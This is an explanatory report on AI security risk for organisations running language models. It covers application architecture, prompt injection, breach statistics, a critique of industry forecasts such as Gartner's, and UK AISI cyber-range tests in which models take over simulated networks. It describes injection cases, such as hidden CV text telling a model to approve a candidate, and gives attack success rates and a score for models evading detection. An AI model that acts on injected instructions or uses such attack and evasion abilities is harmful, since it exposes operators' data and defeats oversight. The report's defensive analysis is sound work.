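# AI Security Risk Forecasts and Threat Modelling for Deployed Language Models

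## What counts as AI security risk for an organisation that runs a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next and adding it. Companies now build these models into customer service, document search, programming tools and much of their internal software, and "AI security risk" has become the common name for the resulting dangers. People use the phrase for at least three things: attacks on the software built around a model, attacks that use AI, whatever the target, and confidential data that employees paste into chatbots. A company that runs a language model has to worry about all of them, but the defences and the evidence differ for each.

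*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact, which is a fairly settled definition. A published percentage usually measures at most one of these.

### The parts of a language model application

A company that sells boilers might use an assistant to answer its customers' email. The model only produces text, and the rest of the assistant is ordinary software that the company's developers wrote or bought.

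When an email arrives, that software assembles one long document for the model. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions, such as to be polite, never promise a refund above £50, and sign as the service team. The customer's email follows. The software also searches the company's files and adds passages that look relevant, called retrieved documents, perhaps the warranty terms and the customer's last order.

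The model's output may be a finished reply or a request, in a fixed format, for the software to run a tool, meaning a function such as "search orders" or "send email". The software runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which may then request another tool. A model that acts this way over several steps is an agent. Permissions determine which tools the software will run and which records those tools can reach. Logs record the input, the model's output and which tools ran.

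Security researchers aim to protect this whole system. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences and found that such systems face the same threats as ordinary software, as well as new ones. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details through a fault in an open-source component. The boiler company's assistant could leak data in the same way, even if the model itself behaved normally.

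Each part can also leak in its own way, and a control on one does little to protect the others. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that access rules on a document store do not protect a secret typed into the system prompt. They also stress the importance of tools, since hostile text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot becomes dangerous once the model can write to a database. If the boiler company let its assistant only draft replies for a clerk to check, a successful attack would produce a strange draft. If the assistant could search every order and send mail unsupervised, the same attack could send other customers' addresses to a stranger.

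### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

A prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. For example, a customer's email might contain a sentence asking the assistant to forward the last ten orders. The model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the developers' instructions. If the model acts on it, the sender has carried out an indirect prompt injection, so called because the input arrives in content the model processes, such as an email or a web page.

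Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. They send the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'", with no inherent distinction between instruction and data.

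Developers label the text with markers that show whether each passage comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give the operator's words more weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a classifier to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. They then changed the labels in a conversation that included some of the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when everything was labelled as the user's words. The style of the text had outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least of this kind of role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

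Labels and training still help. In another of their tests, simple injected commands on a web page worked in 0–2% of attempts against every model but one, and in 26% against that one. So models have learned to separate instructions from data to a degree, but well-disguised text can overcome this tendency, whereas the database has a rule that holds every time. David C concludes that organisations should plan for a risk they can reduce but probably never remove, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

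### Three risks under one name

A draft profile from NIST, the US government's standards institute, divided the field into securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. The draft was open for comment until January 2026, and NIST is now reviewing the comments. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, keeps the same division but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. Defending with AI is mostly a use of the technology, so only the other two headings name a danger from attackers. Leaks by a company's own staff have no separate heading, although vendors publish a good deal about them.

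An attack on an AI system targets a model or the application around it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. Only organisations that run such a tool are exposed to this attack.

In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI, whether or not the victim does. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step turned on. The boiler company would face this threat even if it had never bought an assistant, and the remedy (better passwords and a second login step) doesn't involve language models.

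Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved. For example, an engineer who wants help with a bug might paste company code into a chatbot through a personal account, which puts the code on someone else's servers without any attacker being involved. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, found that source code was the type of data staff most often submitted to outside AI models.

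The categories can overlap, since an attacker may use one model to write the email that hijacks another. A more common problem is that people cite a figure for one thing as a figure for something else. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's press release for the same study, states that employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. In the study itself, 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", so it does not measure unapproved use. A closer measure is the share of users who reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, which was 67%, slightly lower than the year before. Unapproved use probably did grow, because a similar share of a much larger group of users is more people.

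### Vulnerability, incident and breach

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or set off. NIST's glossary definition includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. It therefore covers a management decision to give an assistant too many permissions, even if the code has no faults. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, explains that a vulnerability leads to harm only when someone is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. For the boiler company, the weakness is that the assistant can search all orders while it handles a stranger's message, and the path is an email address printed on the website.

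An incident is an event that harms or endangers security. Verizon counts only events that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Other definitions are broader. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems, so an assistant that mistakenly sends one customer's invoice to another would qualify.

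A breach is an incident in which somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, not just that it might have. A hostile email that makes the assistant delete orders causes an incident, but it causes a breach if the assistant sends those orders to the attacker and the company can confirm this from its logs. A company without logs may never be able to confirm a breach, so it may well report fewer breaches than a company that keeps logs and has the same losses. Shadow AI fits the definition badly, because it is unclear whether a chatbot's provider is an unauthorised party when an employee has willingly given it the data.

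Counting breaches instead of incidents can change how sectors compare. Verizon recorded 3,809 incidents in finance and insurance, almost three times the 1,302 in education, but the two sectors had nearly the same number of breaches, at 1,300 and 1,252 respectively.

### The kinds of evidence, and who publishes them

Claims about AI security risk rest on six main kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
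|---|---|---|
| Analyst forecast | What a research firm expects to happen, often by a stated year | What has happened so far |
| Opinion survey | What security staff believe, fear or plan | Whether the attacks they report took place, or how many they missed |
| Telemetry (data that a vendor's products record on its customers' systems) | How often those products detected a given event | What happened at other firms, or what the products failed to detect |
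| Incident database | That a type of event has occurred, and in which forms | How common it is, since nobody knows how many events go unreported |
| Case report | How one attack unfolded, step by step | Whether that attack is typical |
| Controlled test | How often an attack succeeds under conditions the testers set | How often anyone attempts it in the real world |

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Ye and colleagues' 2% and 70% are attack success rates. Rates from different tests are hard to compare. The experts GAO consulted knew of no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

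Big annual breach studies combine data from several kinds of source. Verizon pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers, and converts them to a common format. This gives it a wider view than any one vendor has, but the contributors change over time, which Verizon acknowledges affects the data. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, a record, but Verizon had also added contributors and begun collecting more bulk data from large public extortion campaigns. The rise is therefore poor evidence that breaches became more common. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, so the edition has no incident data on what attackers did with the models of 2026.

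IBM's yearly study of breach costs, by contrast, includes only organisations that have had a breach. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), it analysed 602 breaches in 17 industries between March 2025 and February 2026. Readers can use the study to compare those organisations' losses, but not to estimate how likely the boiler company is to have a breach.

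Most of these publishers have something to sell. IBM sells security software and consulting. Verizon sells network and managed security services. The research partners it thanks include the model developer Anthropic, as well as Tenable and Qualys, which sell tools for finding vulnerabilities. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also publish accounts of how criminals misuse their models. They can examine conversations that no outsider can, and they have a commercial interest in appearing both capable and careful. Analyst firms like Gartner sell research subscriptions and advice to companies that buy security products and to the vendors that make them. Baker Donelson is a law firm, and law firms gain clients from breaches. These interests don't make a figure false, but they do affect which questions a publisher asks and which results reach the press release.

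Public bodies sell nothing, but they often lack their own data. GAO, for instance, took its examples of AI-enabled attacks from industry reporting. Companies also contribute to some official documents. NIST's current draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), has one contributor from ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice software, as well as contributors from a university and the UK AI Security Institute.

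Independent research is done by people who do not sell a remedy for the problem they measure. Ye and colleagues are close to a clear example, since two authors list no institution and a third is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Such researchers also have incentives, because successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones, and they can rarely see inside the companies whose risks they study.

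## What do industry forecasts predict, and can they be checked?

The research firm Gartner expects AI to account for a large and growing share of companies' security problems before the end of the decade. Between October 2024 and April 2026, it made five numerical forecasts about this, with deadlines from 2027 to 2029. It is too early to know whether they will come true, and for most of them, probably no one will be able to tell even when the deadlines arrive.

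### Gartner's main predictions

Gartner (2026) published the two most specific forecasts on 9 April 2026. It predicted that 25% of enterprise generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025, and that 15% will have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. Aaron Lord, a Gartner analyst, blamed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. He argued that its designers put ease of use ahead of security, so mistakes can surface in ordinary use. If the boiler company connected its assistant to the order database through MCP and forgot to limit the search, the assistant might show one customer another's address even without an attacker.

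Three weeks earlier, Gartner (2026) had predicted that by 2028 half of all enterprise incident response effort will go to incidents involving custom-built AI applications. Incident response is the work of finding out what went wrong, stopping it and repairing the damage. Christopher Mixter, another Gartner analyst, said that companies deploy many such applications before they have fully tested them. Most security teams also lack a clear process for AI incidents, so each one can take longer. The forecast is therefore more about hours of work than the number of incidents. If an AI incident took three times as much work as an ordinary one, AI incidents would take up half the effort when they made up only a quarter of the total.

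The older forecast, about AI agents, dates from 22 October 2024, when Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 companies would trace 25% of enterprise breaches to AI agent abuse, "from both external and malicious internal actors". It warned of outsiders and disgruntled employees who create agents to do harm. In October 2026, Gartner repeated the number and the deadline but changed the cause to "unmanaged machine privileges and legacy credential practices", according to *These are Gartner's top strategic technology trends for 2027* (Gibson, 2026). This means that companies give their own agents too much access, or let them use old passwords and keys. The Chinese business outlet Yicai carried the newer version that November in *Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用* (张, 2026).

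The two versions emphasize different dangers, though they overlap, since the 2024 release also mentioned that agents give attackers more to attack. Criminals can build agents to break into any company, whereas excessive privileges are a problem only for companies that run agents. Gartner may have had good reason to shift the emphasis as more companies adopted agents. But someone who sees the same 25% in 2024 and again in 2026 could easily take the second forecast as confirmation of the first, when it is closer to a new forecast that reuses the number.

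The forecast with the earliest deadline comes from Gartner (2025), which predicted in February 2025 that by 2027 improper use of generative AI across borders would cause more than 40% of AI-related data breaches. Joerg Fritsch, a Gartner analyst, explained that many of these data transfers are unintended. For example, a software supplier might add generative AI to an existing product without clearly announcing it, and a clerk using the product might then send customer records to servers in an unknown country. This resembles shadow AI, except that the clerk may not know the product uses AI.

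Gartner has since added forecasts with later deadlines. In August 2026, it predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit "access control weaknesses and prompt injections" (Gartner, 2026). The wording doesn't specify whether an attack must use both or only one. If one is enough, the forecast is fairly likely to come true, because those two categories cover much of what can go wrong with an agent. In September, Gartner predicted that by 2030, 80% of organisations with public-facing AI would have experienced a cost exhaustion attack, in which someone deliberately makes a model do needless work to run up its owner's bill (Gartner, 2026). Kobie (2026), in the article *Gartner* for the trade site IT Pro, presented this as something businesses need to prepare for within three years or less.

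### The growth these figures imply

Only the two incident forecasts include a starting value, so only they imply a growth rate. The share of applications with at least five minor incidents would rise from 9% to 25% in three years, which at a steady rate is about 41% a year (the cube root of 25/9 is about 1.41). For major incidents, the share would rise from 3% to 15% in four years, or about 50% a year (the fourth root of 5 is about 1.50).

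| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five minor incidents | 9% | 12.7% | 17.8% | 25% | – |
| At least one major incident | 3% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 10% | 15% |

Gartner published only the first and last figures in each row. The others are calculated by assuming steady growth, but they still allow an early check. If Gartner measured 2026 the same way as 2025 and found values near 12.7% and 4.5%, growth up to then would match the forecasts.

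The middle figures also depend on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. If growth is steady, the figure at the start of 2028 would be 25% on the first reading and about 18% on the second.

Neither rate can continue for long. At 41% growth a year, the share of applications with at least five minor incidents would pass 100% by 2033, so it makes little sense to extend the trend much beyond Gartner's deadline.

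The 41% figure is the growth in the share of applications that cross a threshold, and the number of incidents could grow much more slowly. Suppose that every application had the same average number of minor incidents a year and that they occurred at random (a Poisson distribution). Then 9% of applications would reach five incidents in a year if the average were about 2.4, and 25% would if it were about 3.4. A rise in the average of a little over 40% across the whole three years, or around 13% a year, would therefore nearly triple the headline share. Real applications differ a lot, so these averages are only an illustration. The effect is much smaller for major incidents, because the threshold is a single incident. The same calculation gives a more than fivefold rise in major incidents per application.

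The number of affected applications a security team faces also depends on how many applications the company has. If the number of applications doubled every year while the affected share grew by 41%, the number affected would grow about 2.8-fold each year. A company with only one assistant would not see that increase.

### What anyone would need to score them

Scoring a forecast of this kind requires a definition of the event, a denominator (the total that the events are a share of) and a data source that covers both.

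Gartner's April release does not define a minor or a major incident. Suppose a customer's email tries to make the boiler company's assistant forward other people's orders, and the assistant ignores it. An assistant that reads email from the public might reach five minor incidents in a morning if such failed attempts count, but might go years without one if only actual harm counts.

The denominator is just as uncertain, because "all enterprise generative AI applications" could include every prototype or only the products that customers use. A wide definition adds thousands of small tools that nobody attacks, which lowers the percentage without improving security.

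The annual studies by Verizon and IBM start from incidents, so neither can give the share of applications that had none. Measuring that share would require following a representative sample of applications for a year.

| Forecast | Terms that need a definition | What to divide by | Possible source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of applications with five minor incidents by 2028, and 15% with a major one by 2029 | "Minor", "major", and whether failed attacks count | All enterprise generative AI applications, including those with no incidents | A yearly audit of a random sample of applications |
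| 25% of breaches from AI agent abuse by 2028 | "Abuse", and whose agent it has to be | All enterprise breaches, or only those with a known cause | Pooled forensic records, if investigators note the role of agents |
| 50% of incident response effort by 2028 | "Involving", and "custom-built" | All hours or money that companies spend on response | Time records from response teams and the outside firms they hire |
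| More than 40% of AI-related breaches from cross-border use by 2027 | "AI-related", and "improper" | All AI-related data breaches | Breach notices to regulators, if the forms ask about AI and location |

The breach forecast is the closest to being checkable, because several organisations already count breaches every year. But if a company doesn't log what its agents do, breaches caused by those agents won't count towards Gartner's 25%.

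Better monitoring could also bring the measured figures closer to the incident forecasts. A company that installs logging in 2027 will find minor incidents it would have missed in 2025, so the measured share would rise even if the true number of incidents stayed the same.

### What Gartner discloses about its figures

Gartner's release gives no source for the 9% and 3% figures it reports for 2025. They could come from a survey, client conversations or analysts' estimates, which aren't equally reliable. Gartner directs its paying clients to a longer research note on MCP security.

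Gartner gives more detail about some of its surveys. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that over 57% of employees in one survey used personal generative AI accounts for work and that 33% admitted putting sensitive information into unapproved tools. It said it had surveyed 175 employees between May and November 2025. Even with a perfectly random sample of that size, the 33% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 9%.

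Gartner's surveys of companies would not easily supply that figure either. IT Pro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* covered one in which 32% of respondents had experienced deepfake audio attacks on automated voice checks. Because the survey counts respondents and the April forecast counts applications, Gartner would also have to ask each company how many applications it runs and how many incidents each application had.

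In a standard notice, Gartner describes the contents of its publications as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact". This fairly describes a forecast for 2028, but it fits the 2025 baselines less well because a figure for a year that has ended is a claim about what happened.

Anyone who wants to check a forecast later should also save a copy of it. In October 2025, Gartner predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would pass 2,000 by the end of 2026, according to one copy of its conference highlights (Gartner, 2025). Another copy of the same page gives the number as 1,000 (Gartner, 2025). This forecast is about safety more than security, and a count with a deadline is easier to check than most percentages. But if courts had received 1,500 such claims by the deadline, the forecast would have been correct only in the version that gives 1,000.

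### A forecast that has already expired

One of Gartner's older forecasts is a useful test because its deadline has passed. BMC, a software company, quotes the full prediction that, through 2022, 30% of all AI cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples against AI-powered systems. Poisoning means planting false examples in the data a model learns from, and adversarial samples are inputs altered slightly so that the model misreads them. The forecast dates from October 2020 at the latest. G5 Cyber Security's *New Framework Released to Protect Machine Learning Systems From Adversarial Attacks*, a repost of a news story from that month, attributes it to a Gartner report that Microsoft had cited.

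The wording soon changed as other people repeated it. *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021) said that 30% of all cyberattacks would involve data poisoning or a similar method by 2022. This omitted the word "AI", so the 30% applied to all cyberattacks, including phishing and password theft. In August 2023, eight months after the deadline, *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?* (Dash, 2023) quoted the forecast on the website of AIShield, a Bosch business that sells protection for AI systems. The quotation kept the future tense but left out "through 2022", so readers could not tell from it that the forecast had expired. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* also dropped the date.

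It is very hard to say whether the forecast came true. The nearest evidence is a Gartner survey, described in the same VentureBeat article, in which 41% of organisations reported some kind of AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by an internal party and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. The 27% isn't comparable to the forecast's 30%, because it is a share of incidents, many of which may not have been attacks, and it covers malicious attacks of every type. It would presumably include an intruder who used a stolen password to reach a server with a model on it. Anywhere from none to all of the malicious attacks could have used Gartner's three techniques.

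The phrase "AI cyberattack" is also ambiguous. BMC takes it to mean an attack on an AI system. On that reading, Gartner expected 70% of attacks on AI to use other methods, perhaps the same ones that work against any software. If the phrase also covers attacks carried out with AI, the forecast means that 30% of a much larger group of attacks would target AI systems. Checking the forecast would require a different count for each reading, and apparently nobody made either.

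Gartner chose the three techniques before companies had widely adopted chatbots, and the list does not include prompt injection, a term that only came into use in 2022. A single old forecast cannot establish how accurate Gartner is in general, but it suggests that a forecast without a definition or a data source can keep circulating well after its deadline because nobody can show that it was wrong.

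### Single events and things that could happen

Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, avoids the problem of denominators by predicting a single event. Its *Predictions 2026* forecast that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach in 2026 and lead to employee dismissals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* gives the wording as a "publicly disclosed" data breach. One well-documented case would be enough to confirm the prediction, but the dismissals would be harder to verify than the breach because employers seldom explain publicly why someone has left.

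A forecast like this is easier to check but much less useful to a company estimating its own risk. If 10,000 companies ran agents and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a public breach during the year, the chance of at least one breach would be over 99.9%. Forrester's forecast would almost certainly be correct, even though any given company would be very unlikely to have a breach.

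Forrester also publishes a yearly list of threats. In the 2026 edition, it expected enterprises to experience "one or more" of five items, including nearly autonomous attacks by a state and personal AI agents that staff bring into the company. The forecast gives no numbers and can hardly fail, since any one of the five items would fulfil it. The list is still useful as a prompt for discussion, and past editions show how Forrester's concerns have changed. In 2023 its main concern about AI was whether people could trust the data. In 2024 it moved on to disinformation, deepfakes, injection attacks and the AI software supply chain, and in 2025 it added extortion with generative AI. By 2026 much of the list concerned agents. Given this much change in three years, a forecast for three years ahead may well cover the wrong threats.

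Experian, which sells help to companies that have had a breach, forecast that AI agents "could" overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches (Insurance Journal, *AI Agents Could Overtake Human Error as Leading Cause of Data Breaches*, 2026). Experian didn't say how likely this was, so its forecast will not have been wrong if human error is still the leading cause at the end of the year.

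### Forecasts with stated probabilities

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a fixed set of phrases, such as "unlikely", "realistic possibility" and "almost certainly", to say how likely it thinks each development is. Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities on a scale shared by the British government's intelligence analysts. For example, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

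Gartner's percentages, by contrast, describe the size of a predicted outcome, not its probability. For example, Gartner predicts that companies will trace 25% of breaches to agents, but it does not say how likely this is. Taken literally, "will" means 100%, although Gartner's analysts are presumably less sure.

People can score a forecast that states a probability, even if it concerns a single event. A common method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, the score is 0.3², or 0.09, if it doesn't happen and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does. A forecaster who wrote that the event "will" happen would score 1 if it didn't and 0 if it did. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but scores from many forecasts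 are more informative. If the events that the NCSC calls unlikely happen about three times in ten, it is using the word as intended.

The NCSC's boldest judgement was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely to be developed by 2027, and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely". The judgement looks less secure than it did in May 2025, given how quickly models have improved in tests of their attack abilities. Forrester's 2026 list expects nearly autonomous attacks from states, and cites Anthropic's report that a China-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage. Nearly autonomous attacks are not fully automated, though, so anyone scoring the NCSC's forecast would have to decide how much human involvement an attack can have and still count as fully automated.

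Most of its other judgements were harder to prove wrong. The phrase "almost certainly" appears in five of the six key judgements, often in predictions that give the direction of a change but not its size. For example, AI "will almost certainly continue to make elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective". It is difficult to imagine what evidence would have disproved this by 2027.

An earlier NCSC forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, was published in January 2024 and covered the following two years, which have now passed. In its announcement, the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over that period. That may well be true, but nobody can check it, so the stated probability is of little use. Confirming it would require comparing the attacks that took place with those that would have taken place without AI, which nobody can observe.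 A rise in attacks would not be enough, and even a rise is hard to establish when studies such as Verizon's keep adding contributors.

The NCSC also draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot examine its reasons any better than they can examine Gartner's baselines.

Forecasting tournaments try to fix both the event and the probability in advance. The organisers write a question that names a source and a closing date, the forecasters each submit a probability, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. Gartner's breach forecast could become a question about whether, in the edition of Verizon's study that covers November 2027 to October 2028, at least 25% of breaches with a known cause involved an AI agent that misused access the victim had given it. People could reasonably object that this question follows Gartner's newer version, leaves out agents that criminals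 build themselves, and depends on Verizon publishing such a figure. If it does, people who disagreed about the forecast could look up the answer and agree on who had been right.

### The market for securing AI, and who gains from forecasts

Gartner also forecasts how much companies will spend on securing AI. In the August 2026 release that contained its forecast about attacks on agents, it put the market at $2.8 billion in 2026, almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. It expected the market to grow 68.7% in 2027.

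| Segment | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Sales are easier to count than incidents because vendors keep accounts, but the total depends on which products Gartner includes in the market. The largest category, "Other", makes up 48% of the 2027 total, and the release does not explain what it contains.

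The market for securing AI would be only about 1.7% of all information security spending in 2027, which Gartner forecasts at $276.1 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Only 16% govern third-party AI*. Gartner also predicts that half of all incident response effort will go to custom-built AI applications in 2028. These forecasts do not contradict each other, because one covers purchases and the other covers work. They could both be right if companies spend far too little on protecting their AI, which would fit Mixter's complaint that companies deploy AI before it is ready. The 50% forecast may also be too high.

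Spending on security is a poor measure of danger. Companies buy security products because they have had an incident, but also because a regulator, an insurer or an alarming forecast has persuaded them to. If a forecast increases spending and people then treat the growing market as proof of a growing threat, they are relying on evidence that the forecast helped to create.

Gartner's clients include both buyers and sellers in this market, which is some reason for caution. In the February 2025 release on cross-border breaches, Fritsch said that the need for governance and security would probably expand the market for such services. Gartner also recommended that companies budget for products that manage AI trust, risk and security. It supported this with a forecast that by 2026 companies using such controls would consume at least 50% less inaccurate or illegitimate information. That reduction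 would be about as hard to measure as anything in the table of forecasts above. Vendors also use Gartner's numbers. VikingCloud, a security company, presented Gartner's report on its website in *Gartner's Top Strategic Predictions for 2025 and Beyond* (2024), with the 25% agent forecast among the highlights.

None of this means Gartner inflates its figures. It also has a reason to be accurate, because clients who make expensive plans based on bad advice may stop paying for it. But that reason is weaker when clients cannot find out whether the advice was bad.

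Gartner defends its forecasts by arguing that planners cannot wait for perfect data. Daryl Plummer, who presented the agent forecast in 2024, argued that building security into a product is much easier than adding it after a breach. A company designing an agent now has to choose its permissions before statistics for 2028 are available. Gartner's *Building Strategic Assumptions* reported that only 38% of organisations had a formal process for spotting trends, while most did it ad hoc. For organisations without a formal process, an outside forecast at least prompts them to discuss a subject and gives them a figure to debate.

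This is a good argument for much of the forecasters' advice, because that advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. Whether 10% or 25% of applications have frequent incidents, the boiler company should restrict what its assistant can search. Gartner's warning against letting one agent combine sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out also holds at either figure.

The argument is weaker for decisions about quantity, such as how many people to hire for incident response. Gartner (2020) defined a strategic assumption as a plan based on the belief that certain events must occur, and ranked such assumptions as the top emerging risk in the last quarter of 2019. It advised planners to allow for critical uncertainties, and that advice also applies to Gartner's own predictions. If AI applications took up 10% of response work, the boiler company could probably train its existing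 staff, but at 50% it might need a specialist or a contract with an outside firm. It can plan for both cases and start recording how many hours each incident takes. After a year it would have a figure for its own systems, based on a definition and denominator it chose.

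## How fast are the attack abilities of AI models growing?

Gartner's forecasts rest largely on surveys and analysts' opinions, which can miss a change in attackers' tools until companies notice the effects. Evaluators can instead measure what a model can do around the time it is released. Most of these measurements concern AI-enabled attacks, not attacks on AI systems. In April 2026, an AI model took over a small simulated company network from start to finish for the first time. By December, two newer models had taken over a much better protected network in every run they finished.

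### How evaluators measure the ability to attack

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or models attack as a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, described its ranges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Experts build each range from machines, services and weaknesses, arranged so that an attacker has to complete a series of steps. The attacker starts with some access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

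The evaluators give the model a goal and a budget of tokens, then let it work without help. They repeat this several times, recording how many attempts reach the end and the average number of steps the model completes. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with computing power, so each doubling of the computing budget added about the same amount of progress. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails within its budget might succeed with a larger one.

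AISI also sets narrower tasks that test one skill at a time. These are easier to run in large numbers, but an intruder in a real company has to combine many skills over hours or days.

### AISI's results in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a seven-step range that simulates an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the ranges, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished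 both ranges, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which AISI described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

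| Model | Range | Completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Newer Mythos Preview (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Newer Mythos Preview (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

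GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These samples are small, so the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The December result is much more certain, since 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true rate of at least 74% under the same conditions.

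Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three ways those conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The result is still a large advance since April, but it is not an estimate of how often the public version would succeed against a real company.

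AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability. OpenAI uses that label for a model that, without human help, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Another evaluation of GPT-6 Astra found clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluations may differ only because they used different standards for "hardened". On Irregular's measure of evasion, which usually means avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it reached 100% on individual tests of network attack. Since nobody was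 watching Zero Energy, AISI's result is weak evidence about whether an attentive security team would have caught the model in time.

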